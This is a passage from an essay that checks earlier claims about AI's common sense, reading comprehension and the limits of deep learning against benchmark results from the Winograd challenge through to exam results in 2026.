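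Within three years the results looked completely different. One simple way to use a language model on this test is to write the sentence out twice, once with each candidate in place of the pronoun, and choose the version to which the model assigns the higher probability:

$$P(\ldots\text{ because the trophy is too big}) \quad\text{or}\quad P(\ldots\text{ because the suitcase is too big})$$

Researchers also tuned models on thousands of similar pronoun questions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists the scores. The first column below shows scores on 273 sentences from the original collection, and the second on WinoGrande, a larger successor.

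| System | Original sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2018 | 63.7% | – |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 70.7% | – |
| BERT, tuned on pronoun questions, 2019 | 72.5% | – |
| RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), tuned on WinoGrande, 2019 | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3, not tuned, 2020 | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| T5 (a Google model), tuned on WinoGrande and other tests, 2021 | – | 91.3% |
| People | 92.1% (on 143 of the items) | 94% |

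WinoGrande was meant to stay difficult as models improved. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, and an algorithm then removed those that simple classifiers could solve from word patterns. The gap between models and people, 15 points at the start, had almost closed by 2021. The test also had flaws. In one item, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the solver had to decide which of the two "were square". Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the sentences left after filtering had lost their twin, which had protected against guessing by word order.

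The argument that large amounts of text would not help seems to have failed because it treated statistics as something like the number of search results for a phrase, which Kocijan and colleagues later called "much too simple a notion". A large language model bases its predictions on the whole sentence. From many sentences about things that don't fit into other things, it can probably learn that the thing that doesn't fit is usually the one that is too big, even if its training text never mentions a trophy in a suitcase.

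### What the critics concluded

Three of the test's supporters, Davis, Marcus and Leora Morgenstern, co-wrote the 2022 review. Its first author, Vid Kocijan, had built the BERT system in the table as a graduate student. This confirmed a 2011 prediction by the researcher Ed Hovy, who told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge.

The review accepted that systems had largely overcome the test, but concluded that the test was not an adequate measure of common sense. Davis and his co-authors had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out pronouns because people use it to do so, and they now called that a mistake. They saw "little evidence" that language models could do commonsense reasoning consistently well. They also conceded that Hofstadter had been right when he warned Davis in a February 2011 email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever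 brute-force techniques" and no understanding.

Their earlier argument was that the systems could not do the task because it needs common sense, which they lack. The review still holds that the systems lack common sense, but no longer that the task needs it. The alternative is to say that the task did need common sense and that the systems had acquired some from text.

### Tricks or knowledge?

The argument that models got their high scores through tricks rests partly on work by Elazar and colleagues, which the review cites. They attributed the scores to lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and answers or reasoning that leaked in from training data, and the scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these. But Kocijan and colleagues point out that this analysis covered models tuned with labelled examples. GPT-3 had no such tuning and still scored 88.3%.

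Leftover clues can explain only a small part of that score. Another group found that 37 of the 273 original sentences could be solved by association. For example, when a tree crashes through a roof and something must be "repaired", it is the roof, because people repair roofs, not fallen trees. A program that got all 37 right and guessed on the other 236 would average (37 + 118)/273, or about 57%.

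Contamination is a more serious worry, since the original collection had been on the web for years. The best check from that period is another version of the test, which used sentences from an unreleased collection. In 2018, BERT-based systems did no better on it than always giving the more common answer would have. By June 2019 a system had reached 89%, against 96% for people, and it can't have found those answers on the web. WinoGrande scores are harder to trust because the answers to the questions researchers usually report on are public. *WinoWhat* (2025) explains that researchers use the validation set because the answers to the test set are private.

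If the models had only learned to solve pronoun puzzles, they should do badly on other everyday questions, and for a while they did. People average 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal traps. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was at 76.4% on SimpleBench's leaderboard in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable later reached 81.9%. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was at 86.6%, according to Tabbit, a website that summarised the leaderboard.

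Epoch AI notes that the human figure comes from only nine people, who answered just some of the questions. That is too little evidence to conclude that the best models now have more common sense than people. But the models more than doubled their score in about two years on questions unlike Winograd's, which suggests they learned more than a trick for resolving pronouns.

### Questions that models still miss

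*AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, an essay by Marcus and Davis from around the end of 2024, granted that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes. They still made others. In Davis's experiments, an OpenAI model answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the Earth. "Any one example can be fixed", the essay argues, but new ones keep turning up because nobody has found a robust solution.

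In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

The models can take into account that a car has to be at the car wash. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only instructions for structured reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt like those used in commercial products, it was right in none of 20 trials with one version and six of 20 with another.

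*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on a hundred questions of this general kind. One asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired, and another whether to google a solution when the internet is down. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason, got 80.3% right over ten attempts at each question, and GPT-4o, from 2024, got 39.7%. Opus answered 74% of the questions correctly every time. On physical questions like the boat one, the eight models averaged 40%. Translating all the questions into Chinese lowered the average by less than three points, so English phrasing does not explain the errors. Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people, but had no formal human baseline. Ordinary people miss some trick questions, including about one in six of those they tried on SimpleBench.

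*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. Each of its 1,145 questions hides something impossible, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, among distracting numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. Some models noticed the problem and carried on anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the questions. These rates do not show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had got wrong.

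When the models that had failed were then asked about the underlying fact, without the misleading task around it, they answered correctly in most cases. This suggests that both readings of the Winograd result are partly right. The models had learned a lot of everyday knowledge from text, but the test was a poor guide to whether they would use it. The question "What is too big?" points directly to size, whereas nothing in the car wash question draws attention to the car, and the distance suggests a different problem.

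### Three verdicts

Levesque and colleagues' claim about the Winograd Schema Challenge has failed. They said that a large body of text would probably not help a system pass the test, but within about eight years, systems trained on such text came close to human scores. Their weaker and vaguer remark that passing was far beyond the state of the art was true in 2012 and 2016 but has since been overtaken.

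Davis and Marcus's statement that nobody had come close to a satisfactory commonsense reasoner is also out of date, at least for written questions. "Satisfactory" is vague, but a model that scores about as well as nine ordinary people did on everyday trick questions has surely come close. A stricter version, that no system has *reliable* common sense, has held so far. That verdict is a little shaky because neither Tang nor Wu and colleagues tested Anthropic's Fable models, which did well on SimpleBench. These tests are all in text, so they don't settle whether a robot waiter would notice the cockroach.

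The claim that language AI would need hand-built knowledge has held up badly, although none of these papers stated it without a hedge. Levesque and colleagues called it only the most likely path, and that forecast failed on their own test. In a 2019 result, a reasoning program solved 84.2% of the original sentences when people prepared the input and background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software prepared them. This suggests that the reasoning worked reasonably well and the bottleneck was supplying the knowledge, which language models acquired from text.

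Davis and Marcus's more cautious view, that the web-mining programs of 2015 would not be enough, has held for those programs. In an essay from around the end of 2024, they went further and said that AI agents would not work well until there was major progress in common sense, which might need "wholesale revisions in how AI is approached". Agents now complete many software tasks that take a skilled person more than eight hours. SimpleBench scores rose over the same period, which suggests that the progress did come, and developers did not return to hand-built knowledge to achieve it.

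## Claims about reading and inference

Critics who thought software lacked common sense often made their case with stories, because following a story depends on knowing what the writer leaves out. Meanwhile, some journalists were reporting that machines had learned to read. In January 2018 *Newsweek* ran the headline "Robots can now read better than humans, putting millions of jobs at risk", which Marcus and Davis list in their *Bibliography for Rebooting AI*. Systems from Microsoft and Alibaba had just scored slightly above the human score on one measure of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a benchmark of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer is always a string of words in the paragraph, so a system only has to pick out the right words.

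### The lost wallet

In "If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?", the fourth chapter of *Rebooting AI* (2019), Marcus and Davis argued that machines were nowhere near reading. Their main example is a scene from Laura Ingalls Wilder's children's novel *Farmer Boy*. Nine-year-old Almanzo has found a wallet full of money in the street, and his father guesses that it belongs to a Mr. Thompson. Almanzo finds Thompson in a shop and asks if he has lost a pocketbook, an old word for a wallet. Thompson jumps, slaps his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it. He snatches the wallet, counts the notes twice, and remarks with relief that the boy didn't steal any.

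Marcus and Davis asked five questions about the scene. They wrote that people find them easy, but "no AI yet devised could reliably handle queries like these".

| Question | Answer | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Thompson slap his pocket? | To check for the wallet | People keep wallets in their pockets, can feel them through the cloth, and hurry to check when something important may be wrong |
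| Did he already know that he had lost it? | No | People can drop things without noticing |
| What does Almanzo mean by "Is this it?" | "This" is the wallet in his hand, and "it" is the one Thompson lost | The two turn out to be the same wallet |
| Who almost lost $1,500? | Thompson | Losing a wallet means losing the money in it, unless someone gives it back |
| Was all the money still there? | Yes | A man who counts twice and then relaxes has found the full sum |

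Marcus and Davis worked through the reasoning for the slap and for "Is this it?" in detail and said the rest was equally rich. The last two rows are therefore a reconstruction along the same lines. Marcus and Davis argued that Wilder states almost none of this reasoning, and that any newspaper article is similar. For example, anyone who reads that a man played saxophone alongside Ella Fitzgerald in 1990 can tell that the two had met and that she was alive that year.

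On 16 November 2018 they gave the wallet story to the leading model on the website of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and asked four questions, simpler than the five above. The model correctly said how much money was in the wallet and who owned it. Asked what was in the wallet, it answered "counted the money", and it named Thompson as the person who found it. One passage and four questions are thin evidence, but larger experiments from the same years support the same conclusion.

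Marcus and Davis also tried Talk to Books, a Google tool that the news site Quartz had said would answer any question by reading thousands of books. Google had turned the sentences of 100,000 books into vectors, and the tool returned the 20 sentences whose vectors were closest to the question's. When Marcus and Davis asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the 20 answers named Judas, and nine concerned Micah the Ephraimite, a more obscure figure from the Book of Judges. When they changed "pieces of silver" to "coins", only two answers named Judas. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did. The tool also could not list the seven Horcruxes from the Harry Potter novels, perhaps because no book it had indexed lists them in one place. These results refute Quartz's claim, but they are weak evidence about programs built to answer questions, because Talk to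 Books was a search engine.

### What Marcus and Davis thought was missing

*Rebooting AI* traces the failures to three gaps in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. One was compositionality, how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. In August 2018 Google Translate still confused the "works" of an electrician with the "works" of a telephone, as it had in Marcus and Davis's 2015 survey, this time in French. By March 2019 it got their new sentence right, but it failed again if they left off the full stop or changed "electrician" to "engineer". Another gap was the lack of a good way to bring in background knowledge. The last was the lack of what psychologists call a cognitive model, the running record that readers build of who is in the story, what they know and what has happened. Google Translate never built one,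 Marcus and Davis wrote, "because it can't".

The word "not" was a special problem. When someone asked Siri for a fast food restaurant that was not McDonald's, it listed three branches of McDonald's. Marcus and Davis thought the field needed the ordinary operations of databases and older AI, such as making a list of restaurants and removing the ones that appear on another list. But older AI was poor at learning from data, and nobody could write out by hand everything a reader needs to know. They wanted to combine the strengths of older AI and deep learning, and to add common sense. They thought machine reading was possible, but they called robust machine reading "a fairly distant prospect" and said flatly that deep learning would not solve the problem.

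### Experiments that supported the doubters

A system that matches words can do well on SQuAD, because the right answer is usually near words from the question. To test for this, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added to the end of each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. Their software changed key words in the question, such as "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", put in a made-up answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Crowd workers then fixed the grammar. One of the resulting sentences was "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

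Sixteen published models averaged 75.4 before the change and 36.4 after it, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many words a system's answer shares with the correct one. The lower figure is a worst case, because for each question Jia and Liang used whichever of up to five added sentences lowered the score most. With one added sentence chosen at random, the sixteen models averaged about 47, while people's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2. Of the wrong answers from the four models they studied most closely, 96.6% came from the added sentence.

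Jia and Liang then trained one of the models on paragraphs with sentences like these, and its score on the altered test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used a different set of made-up answers, the model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid a few particular names as answers.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied a different shortcut, in the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models answered yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This usually works on the standard training set, where 2,158 examples fit the shortcut and only 261 go against it. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

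Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for only half of them. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test for this task, but on the half of HANS where the shortcut fails, it averaged 4% to 16%, depending on the kind of sentence. Guessing would have scored 50%. BERT always treated sentences like "The judge called the lawyer" as implying their reverse, "The lawyer called the judge". Three linguists who had not seen the test before averaged 97%, and crowd workers averaged 76%.

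McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, and BERT did very well. The network was the same, so much of the earlier failure came from the original training data. Other work had already found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, but the original data had given it little need to use this distinction when judging what follows from a sentence. Even after the change, BERT sometimes fell back on crude rules for kinds of sentence missing from the added examples.

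The most severe result came from a test about arguments. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined a benchmark in which a system is given a reason and a claim and picks the assumption that connects them. In one example, the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, and the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below people without training in the task.

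Niven and Kao then removed the reason and the claim, leaving BERT only the two candidate assumptions. Its best run still scored 71%, because the wording of the assumptions contained clues to the answers. When only one of the two contained the word "not", for example, that one was right 61% of the time. To cancel such clues, they added a copy of every item with the claim reversed and the right answer swapped, much like Winograd's paired sentences. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, no better than guessing. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for this version of BERT, but they had tuned it on only 1,210 examples, too few to show much about what a neural network could learn about arguments.

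All three experiments support the view that the systems of 2017 to 2019 scored well on reading tests while doing little that deserves to be called reading. A science journalist who had spent two months on BERT expressed this view in Curious For Living's *Y Kant AI Read?* (2019): "BERT can't read. Not really."

### A robot sits the University of Tokyo's exam

In 2011 Japan's National Institute of Informatics began the Todai Robot project, an attempt to build a program that could win a place at the University of Tokyo, the country's most prestigious university. "Todai" is the university's short name in Japanese. The project's director, the mathematician Noriko Arai, recalled in a podcast by the computing society ACM (2023) that she first asked someone whether AI could pass by 2020. He said he wouldn't be surprised, and she would probably have given up the idea if he had said no. NII Today's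 *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) gave the official targets as a high score on the national entrance test by 2016 and a pass in the university's own exam in 2021.

In 2015 and 2016 the robot finished in the top 20% of students, and its marks were good enough for about 70% of Japan's universities. But DOGO Books' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016), an article for children, reports that the University of Tokyo required 80% on the national test, and the robot got 525 points out of 950 in its last mock exam. The team gave up in November 2016. Arai told The Japan Times (2016) that AI does badly when a question calls for grasping "meaning in a broad spectrum".

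In her 2017 talk *Can a robot pass a university entrance exam?*, Arai described understanding meaning as "very, very lacking in AI". Study International's *If robots can read and write better than us* (2017) reported that she said she was alarmed that a robot which "could not read or understand" had beaten thousands of teenagers. She took this as a sign that many pupils were memorising without understanding. She later worked on diagnosing schoolchildren's reading skills and found that some could not read their own textbooks (*The Limits of AI*, an interview).

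By 2023 Arai had changed her mind about the exam, telling ACM that the robot would get into the University of Tokyo if it were combined with ChatGPT. She still worried about people who read poorly, because ChatGPT cannot detect its own errors and they might not notice them.

### Reading in 2026

ChatGPT passed the University of Tokyo's entrance exam in 2026. The Tokyo company LifePrompt gave that year's national test and the university's own exams to GPT-5.2 Thinking, and teachers from Kawaijuku, a large chain of cram schools, marked the written answers. According to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026), the model scored 503 out of 550 in science and 452 in humanities. The best human candidates scored 453 in the most competitive science stream and 434 in humanities. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 496 in science, according to The Asia Business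 Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. ChatGPT had failed as recently as 2024, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*.

On the national test alone, ChatGPT scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026 in the subjects that applicants to one of Tokyo's humanities streams usually take (bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams*). Its weakest subject in 2026 was Japanese language, at 90% (Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*).

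Arai's experience is a reason to be careful with these numbers, since the Todai Robot beat four students in five without being able to read. I think ChatGPT is unlikely to have beaten the rest in the same way. The Todai Robot failed on exactly the questions that depend on meaning, and ChatGPT would have needed those marks to outscore the best candidates. The exam questions were also new that spring, so the model probably hadn't seen them in training, and a person marked its written answers.

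The balance between subjects has reversed too. The Todai Robot scored in the top 1% in mathematics but did poorly on questions that depended on meaning. In November 2026 a reporter tried AI tools on the English reading and mathematics questions in South Korea's university entrance exam. The free version of ChatGPT answered all 28 English reading questions correctly but only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions (Jung (2026), *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*). Claude Opus 5.5, which requires a subscription, answered every question in both subjects correctly. The reporter did not control the settings, so this is only a rough comparison of the products, but the settings probably don't explain a free chatbot's perfect reading score.

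Exam passages are short, however, and Marcus and Davis wanted machines that could combine information from across the medical literature or a novel. In 2019 they called it "just fantasy" to ask Alexa to compare how *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* covered the president. Any chatbot with web search can now give a plausible answer to that request. Much less is known about how often such answers are accurate and complete than about how models do on exams, where someone has already chosen the passage and written down the right answer. Leading models have failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, which suggests that they are still some way from reading like a PhD student.

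It is also unclear how much of the fragility that Jia and Liang found remains. Rerunning the old tests would not settle this, because the HANS sentences have been public since 2019 and McCoy and colleagues showed that a model can learn to pass from similar examples. The nearest recent equivalent is the set of car wash questions described in the section on common sense, on which even the best model missed the hidden problem almost half the time. Like Jia and Liang's worst case, that set is a selection of items that a model got wrong. The 2026 models often failed to use facts they had learned, much as BERT could tell subject from object but didn't use the distinction.

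### Scoring the claims

Marcus and Davis's statement that no AI could reliably answer questions like the five about the wallet was true when they made it but no longer holds. It remained true for at most seven years, and probably much less. The wallet questions are a poor test now, because the chapter is on a New York University website and models may have trained on it. The exam results are better evidence, and they cover the same kind of inference from short passages.

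Some of their more strongly worded claims have held up less well. They wrote that deep learning "can't even begin to tackle" Winograd schemas, such as one in which Elsie phones her aunt, "but she didn't answer", and the reader has to work out who "she" is. The page proofs are dated May 2019, and by June, before the book went on sale, a neural network was not far below people on unpublished sentences of this kind, so the claim had already failed. They also wrote that you can't ask a deep learning system what would have happened if Thompson had felt a bulge in his pocket, because such questions are "not even part of the paradigm". That claim has failed too, since people now regularly ask chatbots what-if questions.

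Marcus and Davis's claim that deep learning would not solve the reading problem has failed for passages of the length they used. They could fairly reply that today's models often write and run code, which gives the models the lists and databases they were said to need. But code seems unlikely to help with a question about why a man slapped his pocket. We can't judge from the models' answers alone whether the networks build anything like a cognitive model. The phrase "a fairly distant prospect" is also too vague to score, since seven years might or might not count as distant.

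Arai's view that AI is bad at questions that depend on meaning is out of date, at least for exams. Her project's original goal came within reach of AI about four years after the deadline.

Niven and Kao's conclusion about BERT still holds, because it concerned one model on one benchmark and later models don't affect it. The broader warning from all three experiments, that a system can score as well as people on a reading test and still be easy to mislead, has held so far, mainly on the evidence of the car wash questions. *Newsweek*'s headline was wrong in 2018, because SQuAD measured how well a system could pick out the right words in a passage, and adding a sentence to the passage cut the sixteen-model average in half.

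## Claims that larger neural networks would not be enough

Marcus also used Jia and Liang's result in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), as part of a general case against relying on deep learning. If his diagnosis was right, the failures in translation, common sense and reading shared a cause that larger networks with more text would not remove. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and would need to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence.

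### Ten concerns, nine of them "thus far"

Marcus described deep learning, "as it is primarily used", as a statistical way of classifying patterns based on sample data. That was a fair description of most of the field in 2017. GPT-2 and its successors, however, are generative models, which he had excluded in a footnote as less popular and outside the paper's scope.

Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", and the other contains "may".

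| Marcus's concern about deep learning | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thus far data hungry | Overtaken for new ideas, held for training | A model can use a word after one definition, but its training takes more text than anyone could read in a lifetime |
| Thus far shallow, with limited transfer | Overtaken | One model translates, sits exams and writes software |
| Thus far no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure | Overtaken in practice | Models follow nested clauses, though nobody can say if their way is "natural" |
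| Thus far struggles with open-ended inference | Overtaken | Models draw unstated conclusions from new exam passages |
| Thus far not sufficiently transparent | Held | Developers still cannot fully trace why a model gave an answer |
| Thus far not well integrated with prior knowledge | Overtaken | Models pick up general knowledge from text, and users can add documents |
| Thus far cannot inherently distinguish causation from correlation | Not scorable | "Inherently" concerns what is inside the network, and answers can't settle that |
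| Presumes a largely stable world, in ways that may be problematic | Held | Training text stops at some date, and a model needs search to find out what has changed since |
| Thus far gives answers that often cannot be fully trusted | Held | Models still state falsehoods fluently |
| Thus far difficult to engineer with | Held | Developers can test a model but cannot guarantee how it will behave on new inputs |

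Most of Marcus's doubts about what networks could do are out of date, but his doubts about inspecting and relying on them still stand. The causation row is the hardest to judge. His example was that taller children know more words. He wrote that a network can easily learn that correlation but will have more trouble representing the reason, which is that children learn words as they grow. Chatbots now give that reason when asked, so the example is out of date, even if the claim in the heading can't be scored.

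Some claims in the body of the paper are unhedged, and these have held up less well. Marcus asked how best to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and commented, "No training set will tell us that." That claim has failed, since a model trained on ordinary web text now gives sensible advice about the problem.

The paper's most consequential misjudgement was probably about training without labels. Marcus considered training a network to predict the next frame of a film, so that the film itself supplies the correct answers. Language models learn from text in much the same way. He thought the approach useful, but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". He was largely right about interpretability and debuggability, but wrong about open-ended inference. OpenAI released the first GPT, the forerunner of GPT-2, about five months after the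 paper appeared.

### Learning "schmister"

Marcus illustrated the first concern with an invented word, "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this definition once can say whether they or their best friend has a schmister, and can work out that their parents probably no longer have any. Marcus attributed this to a capacity for representing relationships between "algebra-like variables". He wrote that deep learning "currently lacks a mechanism" for learning abstractions from a definition in words.

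To make the kind of image classifier he had in mind recognise schmisters, an engineer would have had to collect labelled pictures of them and retrain it. A language model does not need retraining to use the new word, because the definition can go into the prompt, which is part of the text from which the model predicts the next word.

Suppose the prompt gives the definition, adds that Ana's sister Eva is 14, and asks if Eva is a schmister. When the network processes the second "schmister", attention gives large weights to the positions in the definition, whose values carry "sister", "10" and "21". Later layers can then combine these with Eva's age and check that

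$$10 < 14 < 21.$$

Researchers understand the retrieval better than the check. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple form of retrieval. One layer marks each position with the word just before it. A later layer finds positions marked with the current word and copies the words at those positions. This works for invented words as well as familiar ones, because the network only has to find a match.

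A network can learn to use newly defined terms without being trained specifically to do so. Contracts, manuals, mathematics textbooks and fantasy novels all define terms and then use them, and a network predicts the rest of such a document better if it refers back to the definition. Training therefore strengthens the parts of the network that do this.

GPT-3 could do this in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it the definition of an invented verb, "farduddle", meaning to jump up and down really fast, and it wrote a sentence about an excited little sister who starts doing "crazy farduddles". The demonstration used a few invented words and had no score, so it doesn't show how reliable the ability was. But it does show that a mechanism existed less than three years after Marcus wrote that there was "currently" none, so the verdict on his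 claim is "overtaken".

Marcus's pessimism came partly from an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to return whatever number they received, $f(x) = x$, and showed them only even numbers, written in binary. They did well on new even numbers but failed on every odd one, giving $f(15) = 14$, for example. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had learned to always make the last digit 0, which turned 1111 (15) into 1110 (14). Marcus tried adding hidden units and layers, but neither helped.

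This is a good reason to doubt that size alone will let a network handle inputs unlike its training examples. But language models are also trained on text so varied that far fewer requests fall outside it, and they use attention, which lets them copy something from one place to another without learning a separate rule for each thing they might copy.

### More layers and more data

Gary Marcus's 2018 paper "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" opens with a remark from 18 December 2017 by François Chollet, then at Google, who wrote the neural network library Keras: "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017." Chollet was talking about most problems that deep learning had already transformed, and he named vision and speech, not writing or reasoning. The remark is reasonable for speech recognition, where systems had already matched human listeners on a standard test and had less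 left to gain, but it can't be scored without an agreed measure of returns.

Chollet (2017) made the stronger claim in a May blog post, *The limitations of deep learning*. He compared a network to someone uncrumpling a paper ball. Each layer makes one simple, smooth movement, and together the movements can flatten a complicated shape if the network has seen examples from all over it. He argued that most computer programs can't be written as a smooth transformation of this kind. He concluded that more layers and more training data "can only superficially palliate some of these issues", and that tasks requiring reasoning, such as programming or applying the scientific method, were out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them".

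He also gave a testable example. He said you could not train a network to read a description of a software feature and produce the codebase, even with hundreds of thousands or millions of such descriptions, each paired with the code that engineers wrote to implement it.

Claims that larger neural networks would not be enough have not held up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working from written instructions, solved most of METR's software tasks that take a person over eight hours.

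Chollet has a partial defence. The network he described turns an input into an output in one pass. In a companion post, *The future of deep learning* (2017), he noted that recurrent networks are slightly less limited because they repeat their transformation in a loop. A language model that writes out its working also runs in a loop, and its text serves as a memory it can reread. The systems that learned to program therefore had a loop and a memory that the network he described lacked. But his claim covered deep learning models in general. For example, he said that a network learning to land a rocket on the moon would need thousands or millions of trial launches, whether it learned from labelled data or by reinforcement.

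In the companion post, Chollet presented his predictions as speculation ("I don't have a crystal ball"). He expected a comeback for search algorithms that generate programs, and thought that neural networks with built-in programming operations would be "far more tractable and useful" than software that writes source code directly. The field took the approach he ranked lower, and models now write Python source code directly.

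Marcus and Davis made a similar claim about method in *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, a *New York Times* essay of 6 September 2019. They wrote that AI had to try "something completely different" rather than get better at what it was already doing. They argued that researchers should stop building systems that merely got better at detecting statistical patterns, and start building systems with a grasp of time, space and causality from the moment of assembly. As evidence, they had asked Google whether George Washington owned a computer. None of the first ten results answered the question, though it requires knowing only when Washington died and when the computer was invented.

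In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis called deep learning from large data sets "inherently limited" and said that anything like human-level intelligence would "require a quite different approach". They were more careful in a footnote in *Rebooting AI*. Google Translate had just fixed its translation of one of their example sentences, and they wrote that the general problems were "likely to continue to arise" as long as the basic algorithm stayed the same.

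The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos had similar doubts. In Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019), he complained that new students were "very seduced by deep learning" and that other ideas were going unexplored.

OpenAI was betting the other way. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), who built GPT-2, found that its performance across tasks rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the network's size:

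$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log N$$

Under this formula, multiplying the number of adjustable parameters $N$ by ten always adds the same number of points. A tenfold increase is expensive, but the line showed no sign of flattening. That October the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told *The New Yorker* that with enough computation and data GPT-2 would "do amazing things". The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* opens with this remark.

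GPT-3 was the cleanest test of the disagreement because it had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was much larger, with 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many, and learned from much more text. It did far better than GPT-2 on the original Winograd sentences and was much better at picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Chollet's phrase "superficially palliate" doesn't fit these results. Marcus and Davis's demand for something completely different doesn't fit them either, since nobody had built concepts of time, space or causality into GPT-3.

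In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) made a narrower claim that has held up better. He saw "no hope of achieving robust intelligence" without systems that have what he and Davis call deep understanding. He found that GPT-2 could tell that a sentence about collecting dry cleaning should end with a place, but lost track of which place. Today's models rarely make that mistake, but they still overlook the car when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. A critic can reasonably say that this is not robust.

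By February 2025 he was complaining, in the headline of a Fortune column, that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". That was true, but it was a much weaker claim than the 2019 one, because a method can fall short of general intelligence and still learn to translate and program. By then, developers had added human feedback and reinforcement learning to plain text prediction, so they too had evidently concluded that scaling up prediction alone was not the best use of their computers.

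### "Jump twice"

Marcus's evidence about hierarchical structure came from an experiment on systematic generalization, the use of known parts in new combinations. A person who learns the made-up verb "dax" can immediately understand "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a small command language called SCAN to test whether recurrent networks could do the same.

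SCAN has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. "Jump" means JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice" means LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. A few rules cover everything. If $T(x)$ is the action sequence for command $x$, then

$$T(x \text{ and } y) = T(x)\,T(y), \qquad T(x \text{ twice}) = T(x)\,T(x).$$

Someone who has these rules needs only $T(\text{jump}) = \text{JUMP}$ to work out every command that contains "jump".

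Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs and trained each one five times. They divided the commands between training and testing in several ways.

| What the network saw in training | What it had to do in the test | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself, other verbs in every combination | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
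| "Jump" only by itself, other verbs in every combination | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The gap between "turn left" and "jump" shows that the networks relied on having examples of an action in many different commands. A network trained without "turn left twice" still gets many examples of the action LTURN, because "walk left" produces it. JUMP appears in training only as the answer to the single word "jump". The network also did not learn to represent "jump" as the same kind of word as "walk". Its vector for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk" (similarities of 0.73 and 0.65), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15.

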